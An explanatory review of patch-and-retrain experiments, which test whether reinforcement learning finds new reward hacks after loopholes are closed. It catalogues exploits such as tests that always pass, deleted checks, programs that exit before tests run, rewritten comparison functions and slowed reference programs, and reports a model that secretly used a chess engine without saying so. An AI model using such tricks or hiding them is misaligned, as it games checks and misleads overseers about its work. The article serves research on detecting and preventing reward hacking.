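# Patch-and-retrain experiments: does reinforcement learning find new exploits after old ones are closed?

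## What is a patch-and-retrain experiment, and what can it show?

In a patch-and-retrain experiment, researchers train a model by reinforcement learning until it earns reward without doing the intended task. They then fix the flaw that allowed this, train again, and record whether, and how soon, the model finds another way to earn reward without doing the task. Companies that train language models routinely fix such flaws, but few researchers have run the full procedure as an experiment, with a set training budget, repeated runs and a comparison group.

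### Training against a stand-in

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A model attempts a task, the attempt receives a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The model in training is the *policy*, and one attempt is a *rollout*. For a language model, a rollout may be a few lines of algebra or a long session of editing files in a code repository. The score is the *reward*, and whatever assigns it is the *verifier*. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two simple verifiers that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train a reasoning model. One compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, and the other ran the policy's computer programs on a set of test cases. Essays and advice can't be scored by such rules, so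 developers use either a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer, or a language model that acts as judge.

All of these are stand-ins for the task. A developer who trains a model to repair software wants correct repairs, but passing the tests only approximates correctness, as *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of coding models, points out. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how loose this approximation can be on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with tests for each. Rajan prompted Claude Sonnet 4 to write code that would pass a task's tests without solving the issue. It produced passing code that behaved differently from the reference solution on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. Code that behaves differently isn't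 necessarily wrong, and the rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8% if we count only tasks where the difference appeared on a case that the issue itself describes. Rajan also told the models to look for loopholes, which a policy in training usually isn't told to do, so the rates depend on the model and its instructions as well as the tests, and they don't predict what training would produce.

Models used as judges can also be exploited. Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models for their reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale training.

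Better verifiers narrow the gap, but theory suggests they are unlikely to close it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a stand-in reward unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise the expected score on the stand-in while lowering the expected score on the true objective. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions partly by chance), this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. A constant reward gives every behaviour the same score, so it cannot guide training. The theorem guarantees that such a harmful change exists somewhere among all possible policies, but whether training from a particular starting point ever reaches it has to be settled by experiment.

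A well-known example of a policy that did find an exploit comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Human players aim to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that it would reflect good racing. The policy learned to steer into an isolated lagoon and turn in a large circle, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the course, but its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players.

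Behaviour like this, which earns reward without doing the intended task, is called an *exploit* or reward hack, and the flaw that makes it possible is a *loophole*. A loophole can lie in the verifier, the environment or the way the two fit together. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such cases, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) doubt that the boat would have circled forever if the targets had been elsewhere or the track had lacked a lagoon.

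How training turns a rare lucky rollout into regular behaviour depends on the algorithm. Many experiments on language models use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek also used. For each prompt, the policy produces several rollouts and the verifier scores them. GRPO calculates each rollout's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If only one rollout in a group of eight gets the point, its advantage is about 2.5. If six get it, each has an advantage of only about 0.5, and if all eight score the same, the policy learns nothing from the group. The calculation uses only the rewards, not how the rollouts got them, so on a prompt the policy cannot otherwise solve, a single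 rollout that succeeds through an exploit gets the full 2.5.

### The cycle and its measurements

The experiment has five steps. The boat race can illustrate them, although OpenAI reported only the first two.

1. Train the policy against the verifier for a set budget.
2. Detect the exploit. High reward cannot reveal it, since the exploit scores as well as honest work or better. Researchers need a *gold check*, a stricter test of correctness that the policy never sees and that gives no reward. For the boat this could be whether it crosses the finishing line.
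3. Patch the loophole. A *patch* is a change to the verifier, the environment or the reward that is meant to close one loophole. The targets in the lagoon could stay down once the boat has hit them.
4. Train again with the patch in place.
5. Record what happens. The boat may start to race, or its score may climb again for some other reason.

One pass through these steps is a *round*.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) ran one small-scale round of patching and retraining. They trained a small language model to solve mathematics problems, with a second language model as the judge. Several of the judges they tried accepted empty phrases such as "Thought process:" as correct answers. The policy almost never produced such phrases on its own, so the researchers first planted them in its fine-tuning data. They later repeated four training runs with a rule that rejected one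 kind of phrase. In two of these, the rule blocked the phrase that the policy had originally exploited. The policy then exploited a different phrase, starting 10 and 20 training steps later than exploitation had begun in the original runs. This is the pattern that patch-and-retrain experiments are designed to detect, but two runs are too few to estimate how often it occurs, and the planted phrases gave the policy ready substitutes.

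Routine maintenance of training environments can look much like a patch-and-retrain experiment. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a language model, describes a dedicated "hack agent" that probed the model's training environments for weaknesses. The developers closed what it found and repeated the process until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. This is a sensible way to clean up environments, but it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning would find, because a purpose-built attacker did the searching instead of a policy trained on reward. The hack agent uncovered many exploit paths that the developers had not observed during training, so the two kinds of search can differ a good deal.

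A proper experiment yields four quantities, two of which are the onset and the rediscovery rate. The *onset* is the training step at which a further exploit's frequency passes a threshold that researchers chose in advance. The *rediscovery rate* is the share of patched runs that reach onset within a fixed training budget. If six of ten patched runs reach onset, the rediscovery rate is 60% for that budget, though a longer budget might give a higher figure.

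Time to the next exploit is the time from the start of retraining to the next onset. The most convenient unit is the training step, which is one update of the policy, but the number of rollouts per step varies between studies. Guo and colleagues used 512 and Lyu and colleagues used 256, so comparing studies requires converting steps into rollouts or total computation.

To count exploits, researchers must first decide which ones are distinct. A boat that circles the lagoon clockwise and one that circles it anticlockwise are using the same loophole. Researchers therefore group exploits that use the same kind of loophole into *exploit classes*. They need to fix the grouping rule before they see the results, because otherwise what they hope to find could affect the count.

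The remaining quantity is success on *held-out exploit classes*, which researchers keep out of training, or out of patching, and use only as a test. A policy that exploits a kind of loophole it never met in training has learned something broader than one trick, but failure on the held-out classes may mean that it learned only the trick.

### Malfunction or optimisation

A patch-and-retrain experiment can distinguish two kinds of failure that may look alike until someone attempts a repair. An ordinary malfunction should end when someone removes its cause, as a brake leak does when a mechanic replaces the line. The learner that circled the lagoon did exactly what the score encouraged, so it had not malfunctioned. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calls the term "reward hacking" unfair to an agent that correctly optimises a flawed objective. If the designers remove the lagoon,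 the algorithm will still strengthen whatever behaviour scores. Training should then drift towards another loophole if one scores better than racing.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states the prediction in general form. Suppose a decision rule ranks option X highest, and its designers add a penalty P that they believe excludes everything of that kind. The next-best option may then be X′, the option most similar to X that does not trigger P. For this to happen, the system must in fact be searching for high scores, and its environment must be rich enough to contain substitutes the designers overlooked, unlike noughts and crosses, where they could list every move. The experiment needs only a weaker claim than Arbital's, that some X′ scores well, whether or not it resembles X.

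Regular failures alone do not show that a system is optimising, because a plain programming error can be regular too. A calculator with one wrong entry in its tables gives the same wrong answer every time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits the errors of AI models into bias, the systematic part, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Errors that are mostly bias look like the steady pursuit of a wrong objective, and errors that are mostly variance resemble industrial accidents. The split is useful for setting aside random lapses, but less useful for telling optimisation from a programming error. Patching can help with that, because a calculator whose wrong entry has been corrected will not go wrong in a new way that serves the same end, whereas an optimiser might.

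The main objection to patch-and-retrain experiments is that any system with many independent bugs will keep failing after each repair, in a different way each time, without optimising anything. A calculator with fifty wrong entries would do this. The objection is serious because training environments and benchmarks do contain many flaws. Rajan cites an audit, BenchJack, that found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks for AI agents, so an engineer who repaired one would leave about twenty others in the average benchmark.

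Anecdotes of recurrence cannot solve this problem. Dharna and colleagues retell how researchers trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. At first the world had no edges, and the hiders learned to grab a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the arena and added a penalty for leaving it. With further training, the seekers learned to "surf" on top of boxes and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the corners of the arena, both by exploiting quirks in the physics software. Exploits did follow a patch here, but the software clearly had several separate quirks from the start, and the anecdote includes no measure of how often agents would have stumbled on them without being rewarded for it.

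The two explanations overlap, since optimisation also needs further flaws to exploit, but they differ on the role of reward. If the failures are merely existing bugs coming to light, a bug that crashes the program and earns nothing should turn up as readily as one that earns full marks, and neither should become more common as training proceeds. Under optimisation, flaws that earn reward should appear in more rollouts over time, and the others should fade. Recurrence is therefore evidence of optimisation only against a comparison without reward pressure, such as control runs that face the same patches but do not reinforce the exploits. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports a partial version of this comparison, using a baseline model that received the same kind of growing list of patches as the policy but never updated its weights.

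A run in which no new exploit appears is harder to interpret. The patch may have removed the last exploit the policy could find, or training may have ended just before the next one emerged. The policy may also have become good enough at the real task that the remaining exploits offered little advantage, which under GRPO would be enough to keep them rare. All three explanations depend on how capable the policy is and how long it trains, so a large model may find new exploits even if a small one finds none in a few hundred steps. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and environments grew more complex.

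## How is a patch-and-retrain experiment set up?

Researchers have to make most of the decisions in a patch-and-retrain experiment before the first training run. If they wait until they have seen some results to decide what counts as an exploit, how long to train or when to stop, they can make almost any patch look like a success or a failure. Under the protocol described here, researchers write down these choices before training, and each study below carries out part of that protocol.

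### Before the first run

The environment needs a verifier with a loophole the policy can find, and a gold check that can detect when the policy has used it. Mathematics problems make this fairly easy because each has one right answer. Lyu and colleagues used a judging model to reward their policy. Their gold check was a simple program that compared the policy's final boxed answer with the correct one. To test the program, they marked 200 responses by hand without seeing its verdicts. Their marks matched the program's on 195, and the other five were correct answers that the policy had not put in a box.

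Programming tasks need more careful design. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an environment of 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong test cases. A correct program fails these tests, so a program that passes is almost certainly a hack. But honest work earns nothing, so the environment can't show what a policy does when it has a fair chance of solving the task. In *SimHack* (2026), both honest solutions and hacks can earn reward. A program earns half a point for compiling and three more for passing either the full set of tests or a weaker check that contains the loophole. The researchers label every rollout as a hack, correct or other.

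A patch-and-retrain experiment also needs a definition of an exploit that other people could apply. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) counts a response as an exploit if it earns the reward while the loophole exists and fails once the loophole is gone. To test whether a policy is copying answers from a leaked hint, experimenters can swap in a wrong hint and see whether the policy fails. This definition leaves out rollouts that tamper with the tests but also solve the task. Those are worth logging separately, since they may be the first sign that tampering is becoming a habit.

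The onset threshold determines when in training an exploit counts as having started. Every ten training steps, Lyu and colleagues had the policy answer 100 evaluation problems twice. For each known pattern of empty answer, they calculated the share of the 200 responses that fit the pattern and were wrong but approved by the judge. Onset came when this share was at least five percentage points above its starting value at two evaluations in a row. Subtracting the starting value excludes the judge's ordinary mistakes, and requiring a second evaluation makes it less likely that a chance fluctuation counts as onset.

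Training has to run long enough for slow-developing exploits to appear. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that could rewrite the tests that graded them. Early on they often did so, but mostly failed because their own solutions could not pass the rewritten tests. They then went back to solving the problems, and when that brought too little reward, they returned to rewriting tests with a different strategy. If training had ended while the models were back to solving problems, the run would have been recorded as free of exploits.

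One way to choose a training budget is to test it on a verifier with an obvious flaw. Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted any answer outside a box, and the policy exploited it from step 150, so their budget of 300 steps was long enough to find an easy exploit, though perhaps not a subtle one.

Finally, researchers have to decide how many times to repeat each run with a different random seed. With three seeds, the rediscovery rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so ten would be more useful. This is practical for small models. The main runs by Lyu and colleagues averaged 4.8 hours on one graphics processor, so ten seeds in each of five conditions would take about 240 processor-hours, roughly what their whole study used.

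### Running the rounds

The researchers train each run for the full budget and save copies of the policy at the start, at onset and at the end. To identify the loophole, they read rollouts that the verifier accepted but the gold check rejected. After patching the loophole and confirming that the patch works, they train again with the same budget and onset rule.

Each round should close only one loophole. Developers rarely work this way, for good practical reasons. In the single training run described in *Avalon-M1* (2026), the developers merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories and also changed the software that ran the environments. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a lenient judging model had let invalid tool use through, and the reward kept collapsing. The developers strengthened the checks, shortened the rollouts and gave zero reward for malformed tool calls. Training then remained stable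 from step 170 to step 270, but an outsider can't tell which of the three changes was responsible, or whether another exploit would have appeared by step 400.

The experiment also needs a rule for when to stop patching. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a loop in which one model attacks a verifier and another repairs it. The loop ends after a set number of iterations and may end earlier if the attacker fails within its allotted attempts. A similar rule would suit a patch-and-retrain experiment, such as stopping after two successive rounds in which no seed reaches onset or after six rounds in total, whichever comes first.

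In an experiment on rediscovery, stopping by eye after several rounds with few new exploits would make the environment look more secure than it is. Stopping this way makes sense for game testing. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, trained a succession of agents at the games company Electronic Arts to find weak spots in the computer-controlled goalkeeper of an ice hockey game. They ended one experiment by hand after 30 rounds because only three of the last 11 had produced a strategy worth keeping.

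### What each kind of patch leaves open

The simplest patch rejects a known pattern by rule. This takes little effort and is precise, but it doesn't stop similar exploits. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) showed how much this can matter using an arithmetic game from *Countdown-Code* (2026). The policy must combine given whole numbers to reach a target, and it returns both a solution and the function that tests it. It can cheat by returning a test that always passes, by deleting the check that it has used each number once, or by substituting an easier problem. Before reinforcement learning, it used these exploits in 2.0%, 1.6% and 0.8% of rollouts respectively.

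With no intervention, the always-passing test spread to most rollouts. When Ward and colleagues penalised it, the policy stopped using it and deleted the check on about 26% of rollouts. The size of the penalty made little difference. This shows how readily a policy can move to an exploit that a rule doesn't cover, although it was not a second round, because the penalty applied from the start of training. Their detector recognised only the always-passing test, so anyone relying on it would have thought the final policy was honest.

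Repairing the tests can close the loophole itself instead of blocking one way of using it, but the new tests may also reject correct work. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of the tests rejected the reference solution. In training, such a test would deny reward to correct solutions and make any remaining exploit more rewarding by comparison.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) gives a small example of this effect. A language model with one billion parameters wrote short texts under a list of formatting rules. A hidden part of the reward gave it points for using the word "silver", which was not in the instructions. The researchers then added a rule against the letter "v", so that using "silver" lowered the model's score on the visible task. The rule encouraged the exploit, because so many ordinary words contain a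 "v" that the visible score became hard to raise and the hidden reward was the easiest gain left.

Experimenters can also leave the environment unchanged and withdraw reward from strategies found in earlier rounds. Fuchs and colleagues gave an agent nothing for a goal if it used the same type of shot as an earlier agent, from within two metres of that agent's average position. This forces each new agent to look for a different strategy without anyone having to fix the goalkeeper. However, the weakness is still in the game, so the method can't show whether a real fix would work or would create a new weakness. The excluded area can also miss part of a strategy. One agent shot from two different places depending on where it started, and about a third of its shots came from outside the excluded circle, so the next agent could still earn reward for copying them.

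Researchers can also add a written rule to the prompt, but this is the weakest kind of patch because the exploit still earns its reward. Liu and colleagues wrote their patches into the prompt, and many of them addressed an exploit's wording but not its mechanism. A written rule may even backfire. When Prime Intellect told its model not to write about metals or metallic colours, use of "silver" began to rise sharply at step 41, compared with step 64 without the instruction. In a model with three billion parameters, the rise began at steps 53 and 66 respectively. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made related words more likely, but it gives only one figure per condition, so chance could explain some of the difference.

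When the verifier is a reward model, the usual patch is to retrain it. In *iterated* reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of the latest policy's answers, and developers retrain the reward model on those choices before training the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, with eight seeds for almost every set-up. They use "overoptimisation" to mean that a policy scores well on the reward model without satisfying the people whose preferences the model is meant to predict. In their experiments, a much larger reward model made the choices in place of people and also served as the gold check.

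The gap between the two scores narrowed from round to round in their best set-up, which retrained the reward model on the choices from all rounds so far. Gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. These results are encouraging for retraining, but they give little information about particular exploits. Retraining can change the score of every possible answer, so it is hard to tell which loophole a round closed or whether it opened another.

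### Repairing a reward with feedback

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tried something between a hand-written patch and a new reward model. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the reward that a person wrote and learns a correction to it:

repaired reward = original reward + *g*

The correction *g* is a neural network that adjusts the reward for each move from one situation to the next. The method was tested in four simulated environments where the original reward leads to exploits. In one, a fleet of self-driving cars earns reward for the average speed of all vehicles and learns to block a motorway on-ramp so that traffic already on the motorway doesn't have to slow down. In another, the policy gives insulin to a patient with diabetes. The original reward puts too much weight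 on the cost of treatment, so the policy saves money in ways that harm the patient's health.

In each round of PBRR, the researchers train a policy on the current reward, then compare its rollouts with those of a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. They record which rollout of each pair is better and fit *g* to all the preferences collected so far. The number of preferences per round ranged from 361 in the traffic environment to 6,241 in a simulation of pandemic lockdowns. A program generated these preferences from the true reward, with some random error, so the study doesn't show how well the method works with real people.

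Many corrections would fit the same preferences, and the researchers wanted one that changed as little as possible. They chose *g* to minimise

*L*(preferences) + λ₁*L*⁺ + λ₂*L*⁻

where the first term measures how badly the repaired reward predicts the preferences. The term *L*⁺ penalises any correction to pairs of rollouts that the original reward already ranks correctly. *L*⁻ applies where the original ranking is wrong, and penalises corrections to the better rollout. The cheapest way to put the ranking right is then to lower the reward of the worse one, which is what a patch ought to do to an exploit. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so the preferences gradually count for more.

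The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy in all four environments. Because a repair might work only for the policies used to make it, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired rewards with fresh seeds in the traffic, pandemic and diabetes environments. With the original amount of training, these did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. When training continued for much longer, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic environments but eventually deteriorated in the diabetes environment.

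A likely reason is that the preferences came from policies with limited training, and a policy trained for much longer can reach behaviour that no preference covered. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise users to train new policies for only as many steps as they used during the repair. That is reasonable for someone who wants a working policy, but an experiment on rediscovery should also include the longer run. Without it, the diabetes repair would have been recorded as a complete success. The decline alone doesn't prove that the policy found a new exploit, and someone would have to examine how it was treating the patient to find out.

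### Restarting or continuing

After a patch, researchers can retrain the original model or continue training the one that learned to exploit. Restarting shows whether a model can still learn exploits in the patched environment, while continuing shows whether the tendency to exploit persists after the loophole is closed. Lyu and colleagues restarted from the same model with the same seed, so that the patch was the only intended difference between the two runs. Fuchs and colleagues trained a new agent in every round. Avalon-M1's developers made their fixes during the run, which saves computation but doesn't test the two questions separately.

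Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points for each new round: the original fine-tuned model, the previous round's final policy, and a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Blending led to steady improvement on average, but the seeds that had overoptimised most strongly did not recover.

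Exploiting may be hard to unlearn, but the experiment allows other explanations. Wolf and colleagues attribute part of the failure to a loss of variety. After long training, a policy produces much the same answers each time, which leaves the algorithm few alternatives to reinforce. Each group's reward model also learned from the answers of that group's own policies, so the groups did not face identical patches. A patch-and-retrain experiment can avoid this second problem by using the same patched verifier for every starting point.

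The loss of variety is harder to avoid, and with GRPO it could produce a misleading result. Suppose a policy uses one exploit in every rollout and the patch reduces the reward for that exploit to zero. Every rollout in a group would then get the same reward, so the policy would stop learning and would find no new exploit even if one existed.

Habits can also depend on the prompt. In *Countdown-Code*, researchers trained two models with a prompt that included a sentence pointing out the loophole, and both exploited it almost 100% of the time. When the researchers removed that sentence, the exploit almost disappeared. A test for habit should therefore use the training prompt, and perhaps repeat the measurement with a different one.

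A good design would train three models in the same patched environment: the original model, the model that learned to exploit, and a model that had trained for equally long against a secure verifier. The third is necessary because the exploiting model has had more practice at the task than the original. If the exploiting model finds the next exploit sooner than the third model, its history of exploiting is the likely cause.

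### Control runs

An exploit that appears after a patch may be unrelated to the patch or to training, even with a clear definition and a fixed budget. Each control run changes one thing to rule out one alternative explanation.

| Control run | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| No patch, new seeds | A different seed would have led to a different exploit anyway. |
| A patch that closes nothing | Stopping and restarting the training changed the result. |
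| A secure verifier | The detector raises false alarms, or the behaviour spreads without earning reward. |
| Equal search without updates | The exploit was common enough to turn up by chance. |

Fuchs and colleagues ran the first of these controls by training 20 agents with different seeds and full reward for every goal. Nine settled on a snapshot from the left of the goal and 11 on a backhand shot from the right. Because 20 seeds produced only two strategies, the withdrawal of reward explains a new kind of shot in a later round much better than a change of seed does.

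A patch that closes nothing can serve as a placebo control. For instance, researchers could add a rule against a phrase that the policy never produces and otherwise treat the run like a patched one. Lyu and colleagues came close to this in two of their four patched runs, where they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most readily, although the policy had first exploited a different one. The policy again started with the same pattern as before, so restarting with a new rule in place was not enough to change which pattern it exploited first.

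Lyu and colleagues' secure verifier was a judge that accepted each of their empty answers on at most 0.4% of problems. No policy trained against it reached onset. *Shallow Beliefs* describes a similar control, a version of the coding environment with all its known vulnerabilities patched. Prime Intellect kept the task the same and removed the hidden reward for "silver", which shows how common the word becomes when it is not rewarded.

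The last control gives the original model as many attempts as the trained policy had, without updating its parameters. For the runs of Lyu and colleagues, this would mean 76,800 rollouts. If the original model used an exploit in 0.1% of them, it would produce about 77 examples without training. Finding 77 examples in a training run would therefore not be evidence that reinforcement learning had discovered anything, but a rise from 0.1% to 30% of rollouts would be. The comparison is fair only if the untrained model gets the same prompts as the policy. The attacking model in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* could not serve as this control, because it can read the verifier's code and its prompt asks it to cheat.

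## How can one tell that a loophole is closed and that the next exploit is new?

A policy that exploits its reward again after a patch may be using the old exploit because the patch failed, a variant that looks different but uses the same flaw, or an exploit that uses a different flaw. The training curves look alike in all three cases, with reward rising while the gold check's score stays low. If the old exploit still works, the experiment has mostly tested the skill of the person who wrote the patch. A variant shows that the patch was too narrow. Training has found a second loophole only if the exploit uses a different flaw.

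Suppose a policy has to write a program that returns the largest number in a list. The verifier runs the program on two lists, [4, 9, 2] and [7, 1, 5], which the policy can read. The policy learns to write a program that returns 9 if the list is [4, 9, 2] and 7 otherwise. Four rounds of patching might then go like this:

| Patch | What the policy's program does next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reject programs containing "[4, 9, 2]" | Contains the same list without the spaces | Old exploit still works |
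| Ignore spaces when searching for the list | Returns 9 if the numbers add up to 15, otherwise 7 | Variant |
| Test on random lists | Returns an object that counts as equal to any number | Different flaw |
| Accept only ordinary whole numbers | Quits before the tests run, which the verifier records as a pass | Different flaw |

The policy made four rediscoveries if we count every new program, three if we leave out the old exploit, and two if we count only different flaws. A researcher who used just two broad classes, "knows the answers" and "interferes with the tests", would count one.

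To decide whether two exploits share a flaw, researchers can write a repair for the new exploit that changes how the verifier checks answers, remove the earlier patches, and replay the old exploit. If the repair stops the old exploit too, the two share a flaw. For example, testing on random lists stops the program that adds up the numbers and would also have stopped the original program. Accepting only whole numbers would not have stopped the original program, so the exploit it fixes relies on a different flaw. The method still requires judgement, because a broad repair can make separate flaws look like one. Running the program in isolation and reading back only a number, for instance, would stop both of the last two exploits in the table. Researchers should therefore publish the repairs they used for the comparison.

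*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* reports a real case of the same problem. The same model played both attacker and repairer on the tests for a task in the astronomy library Astropy. The attacker disabled the function that compared results, and when the repairer wrote a new one, the attacker overwrote it. After further repairs, the attacker made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests and exited early. These are five attacks but arguably three flaws. The first two attacks worked because submitted code could change the comparison function, and the last two worked because the verifier did not require every test to run.

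### Checking a patch before retraining

Researchers can test whether the old exploit still works before retraining. After the patch, the old exploit should fail, a correct solution should still pass, and the patched verifier's results should match those of the gold check.

To check that a loophole is closed, researchers should replay saved rollouts against both the old verifier and the patched one. The exploit has to succeed against the old verifier, because otherwise its failure against the patched one could be due to an error in the replay. Rajan found such an error in the code for the audit of programming tasks. A script inserted the parts of an exploit that fit, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway.

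Replay is harder when the environment reacts to the policy. Fuchs and colleagues warn that an agent trained before a change to the goalkeeper can't be used to test whether the change worked. Small differences in the goalkeeper's movements may make the agent fail even if the weakness is still there, so a human tester has to imitate the old strategy.

The second check needs more than one correct solution, because a patch may accept one and block others. This happened in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026). The Astropy study replayed a collection of known solutions and also had a model solve each task from scratch. One repair accepted all 11 known solutions to a task but rejected a new one, because the verifier no longer received a file that the new solution needed.

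Software security has a similar routine. According to *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), graders usually look at whether the original attack still crashes the program and whether the reference tests still pass. A superficial fix can satisfy both conditions, so the third check uses fresh rollouts. Researchers sample rollouts that the patched verifier accepts and count how many the gold check rejects.

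The gold check can be wrong too, especially if it is just a larger set of tests. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), a model wrote extra tests to distinguish accepted solutions from the reference solution. These tests rejected 26.8% of the solutions that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 problems with test files they could read and edit, and kept some tests hidden. On the 145 problems with sound tests, three programs by Claude Code passed all the hidden tests by relying on patterns in the test data, without solving the problem in general. Two of its legitimate programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Researchers should therefore read a sample of rollouts on which the verifier and the gold check agree, as well as those on which they differ.

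### Why a clean run is not proof

A new training run might miss the old exploit even without a patch, so retraining without replaying the exploit is not enough to show that the patch worked. Fuchs and colleagues ran their search for goalkeeper weaknesses with two seeds, and each found a strategy the other missed. In their 20 ordinary training runs, nine agents settled on the snapshot from the left. At that rate, one new run would miss the snapshot 55% of the time without a patch. Three runs would all miss it about 17% of the time, and five runs about 5%.

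Language models vary in this way too. The policy trained by Lyu and colleagues exploited one of their judges in only one of three runs, although the judge had the same weaknesses each time. Between runs, the researchers also varied how often they planted each empty phrase, so the difference may not be due to chance alone.

Dozens of attempts can miss a rare exploit. Zhong and colleagues studied a task that rewards programs for running faster than a reference program. Attackers that could read the verifier's code succeeded twice by slowing the reference program down, and one of these attacks produced a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts without access to the code found this trick. A training run makes far more attempts. One of Lyu and colleagues' runs had 76,800 rollouts, so an exploit that appears once in 10,000 rollouts would appear about eight times, and each appearance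 could earn reward. Replaying the exploit directly takes less compute than retraining and shows more clearly whether the loophole is closed.

### An audit that had to be corrected

In June 2026, the first version of Rajan's audit reported that an automated process had repaired 9 of 11 programming tasks. That figure relied on a judging model's assessment of the repairs. For a later revision, Rajan ran the repair tests, and most of the claimed repairs failed.

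To generate exploits, Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 a description of a software issue, the tests a solution had to pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, labelled as the fix it must not submit. The model proposed up to three exploits per task. Rajan ran the 127 exploits in which the model had expressed enough confidence. Of these, 25 passed the tests, across 14 tasks. One returned the value the test expected, regardless of the input's content. Another checked which function had called it and behaved differently only inside two particular tests.

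A proposal that passed the tests could be a correct solution rather than an exploit. On three of the 14 tasks, the only code that passed was the reference solution, apart from trivial differences. Rajan ran the remaining proposals and the reference solutions on the same inputs and compared the results, which left 11 exploitable tasks. The comparison mattered more when Rajan hid the reference solution from a newer attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Of its 91 passing "exploits", 28 turned out to be the reference solution. Without this step, a patch-and-retrain experiment could count correct solutions as rediscovered exploits.

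A scoring rule then selected 11 tasks for repair, eight of which were exploitable. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests meant to fail on each exploit, and a judging model predicted whether each test would block it. Over four runs, the judging model produced 92 verdicts that a test blocked its exploit. Rajan ran each test on both the reference solution and the exploit, which settled 61 of these verdicts. Thirty of the 61 were wrong. In 14 cases the reference solution failed the test, and in the other 16 the exploit passed it.

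Three of the four runs discarded tests that the reference solution failed, so the judge never saw them. This removed all errors of that kind, but the judge was still wrong on 16 of the 42 verdicts that execution could settle in those runs.

The results for whole tasks were worse, because a repair counts only if it blocks every known exploit of the task. In the run without the filter, the judge reported repairs to seven of the eight exploitable tasks, but execution confirmed only one. In one of the filtered runs, execution confirmed two of five. That comparison is unreliable because a file mix-up caused the filtered runs to target the wrong exploits.

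Eight tasks are too few for a precise error rate, and all the models came from one family. The audit also doesn't show that models can't write good repairs. Rajan later used newer models, decided each case by running the test, and obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong solutions in a public set of training data. The mistake was to accept the judge's verdict without running the test. If someone had retrained a policy on the seven "repaired" tasks, six would have had no confirmed repair, and they could easily have mistaken an old exploit for a new one.

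### Closing a loophole or clarifying the task

A change to the instructions can stop an exploit without changing the verifier. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment by Dean Valentine in which OpenAI's model Astra plays chess against a strong opponent. The prompt described the game as a test of "your ability to play chess", and Astra scored only if it won. Astra could also access the chess engine Stockfish on the same machine. It used Stockfish in all 20 attempts, winning 19 games and drawing one, and never mentioned this in its final answer.

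Hoang then changed the phrase to "your own ability" and defined it as the capacity to perform a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition did not forbid the engine, but Astra did not use it in any of five attempts and lost every game. Hoang also tried 41 other versions of the prompt and tested the five most promising ten more times each. Astra used the engine in zero to three of the ten games, depending on the wording. Hoang never trained the model.

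Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably take "your ability" to include the tools within reach, so the original result may show a misunderstanding rather than a knowing violation. The size of the effect makes this plausible. Brendan Long objects that people who rely on an AI system can't try every phrasing and need to know beforehand that it will do what they intended. That is a good reason to worry about the original behaviour even if it was an honest misreading.

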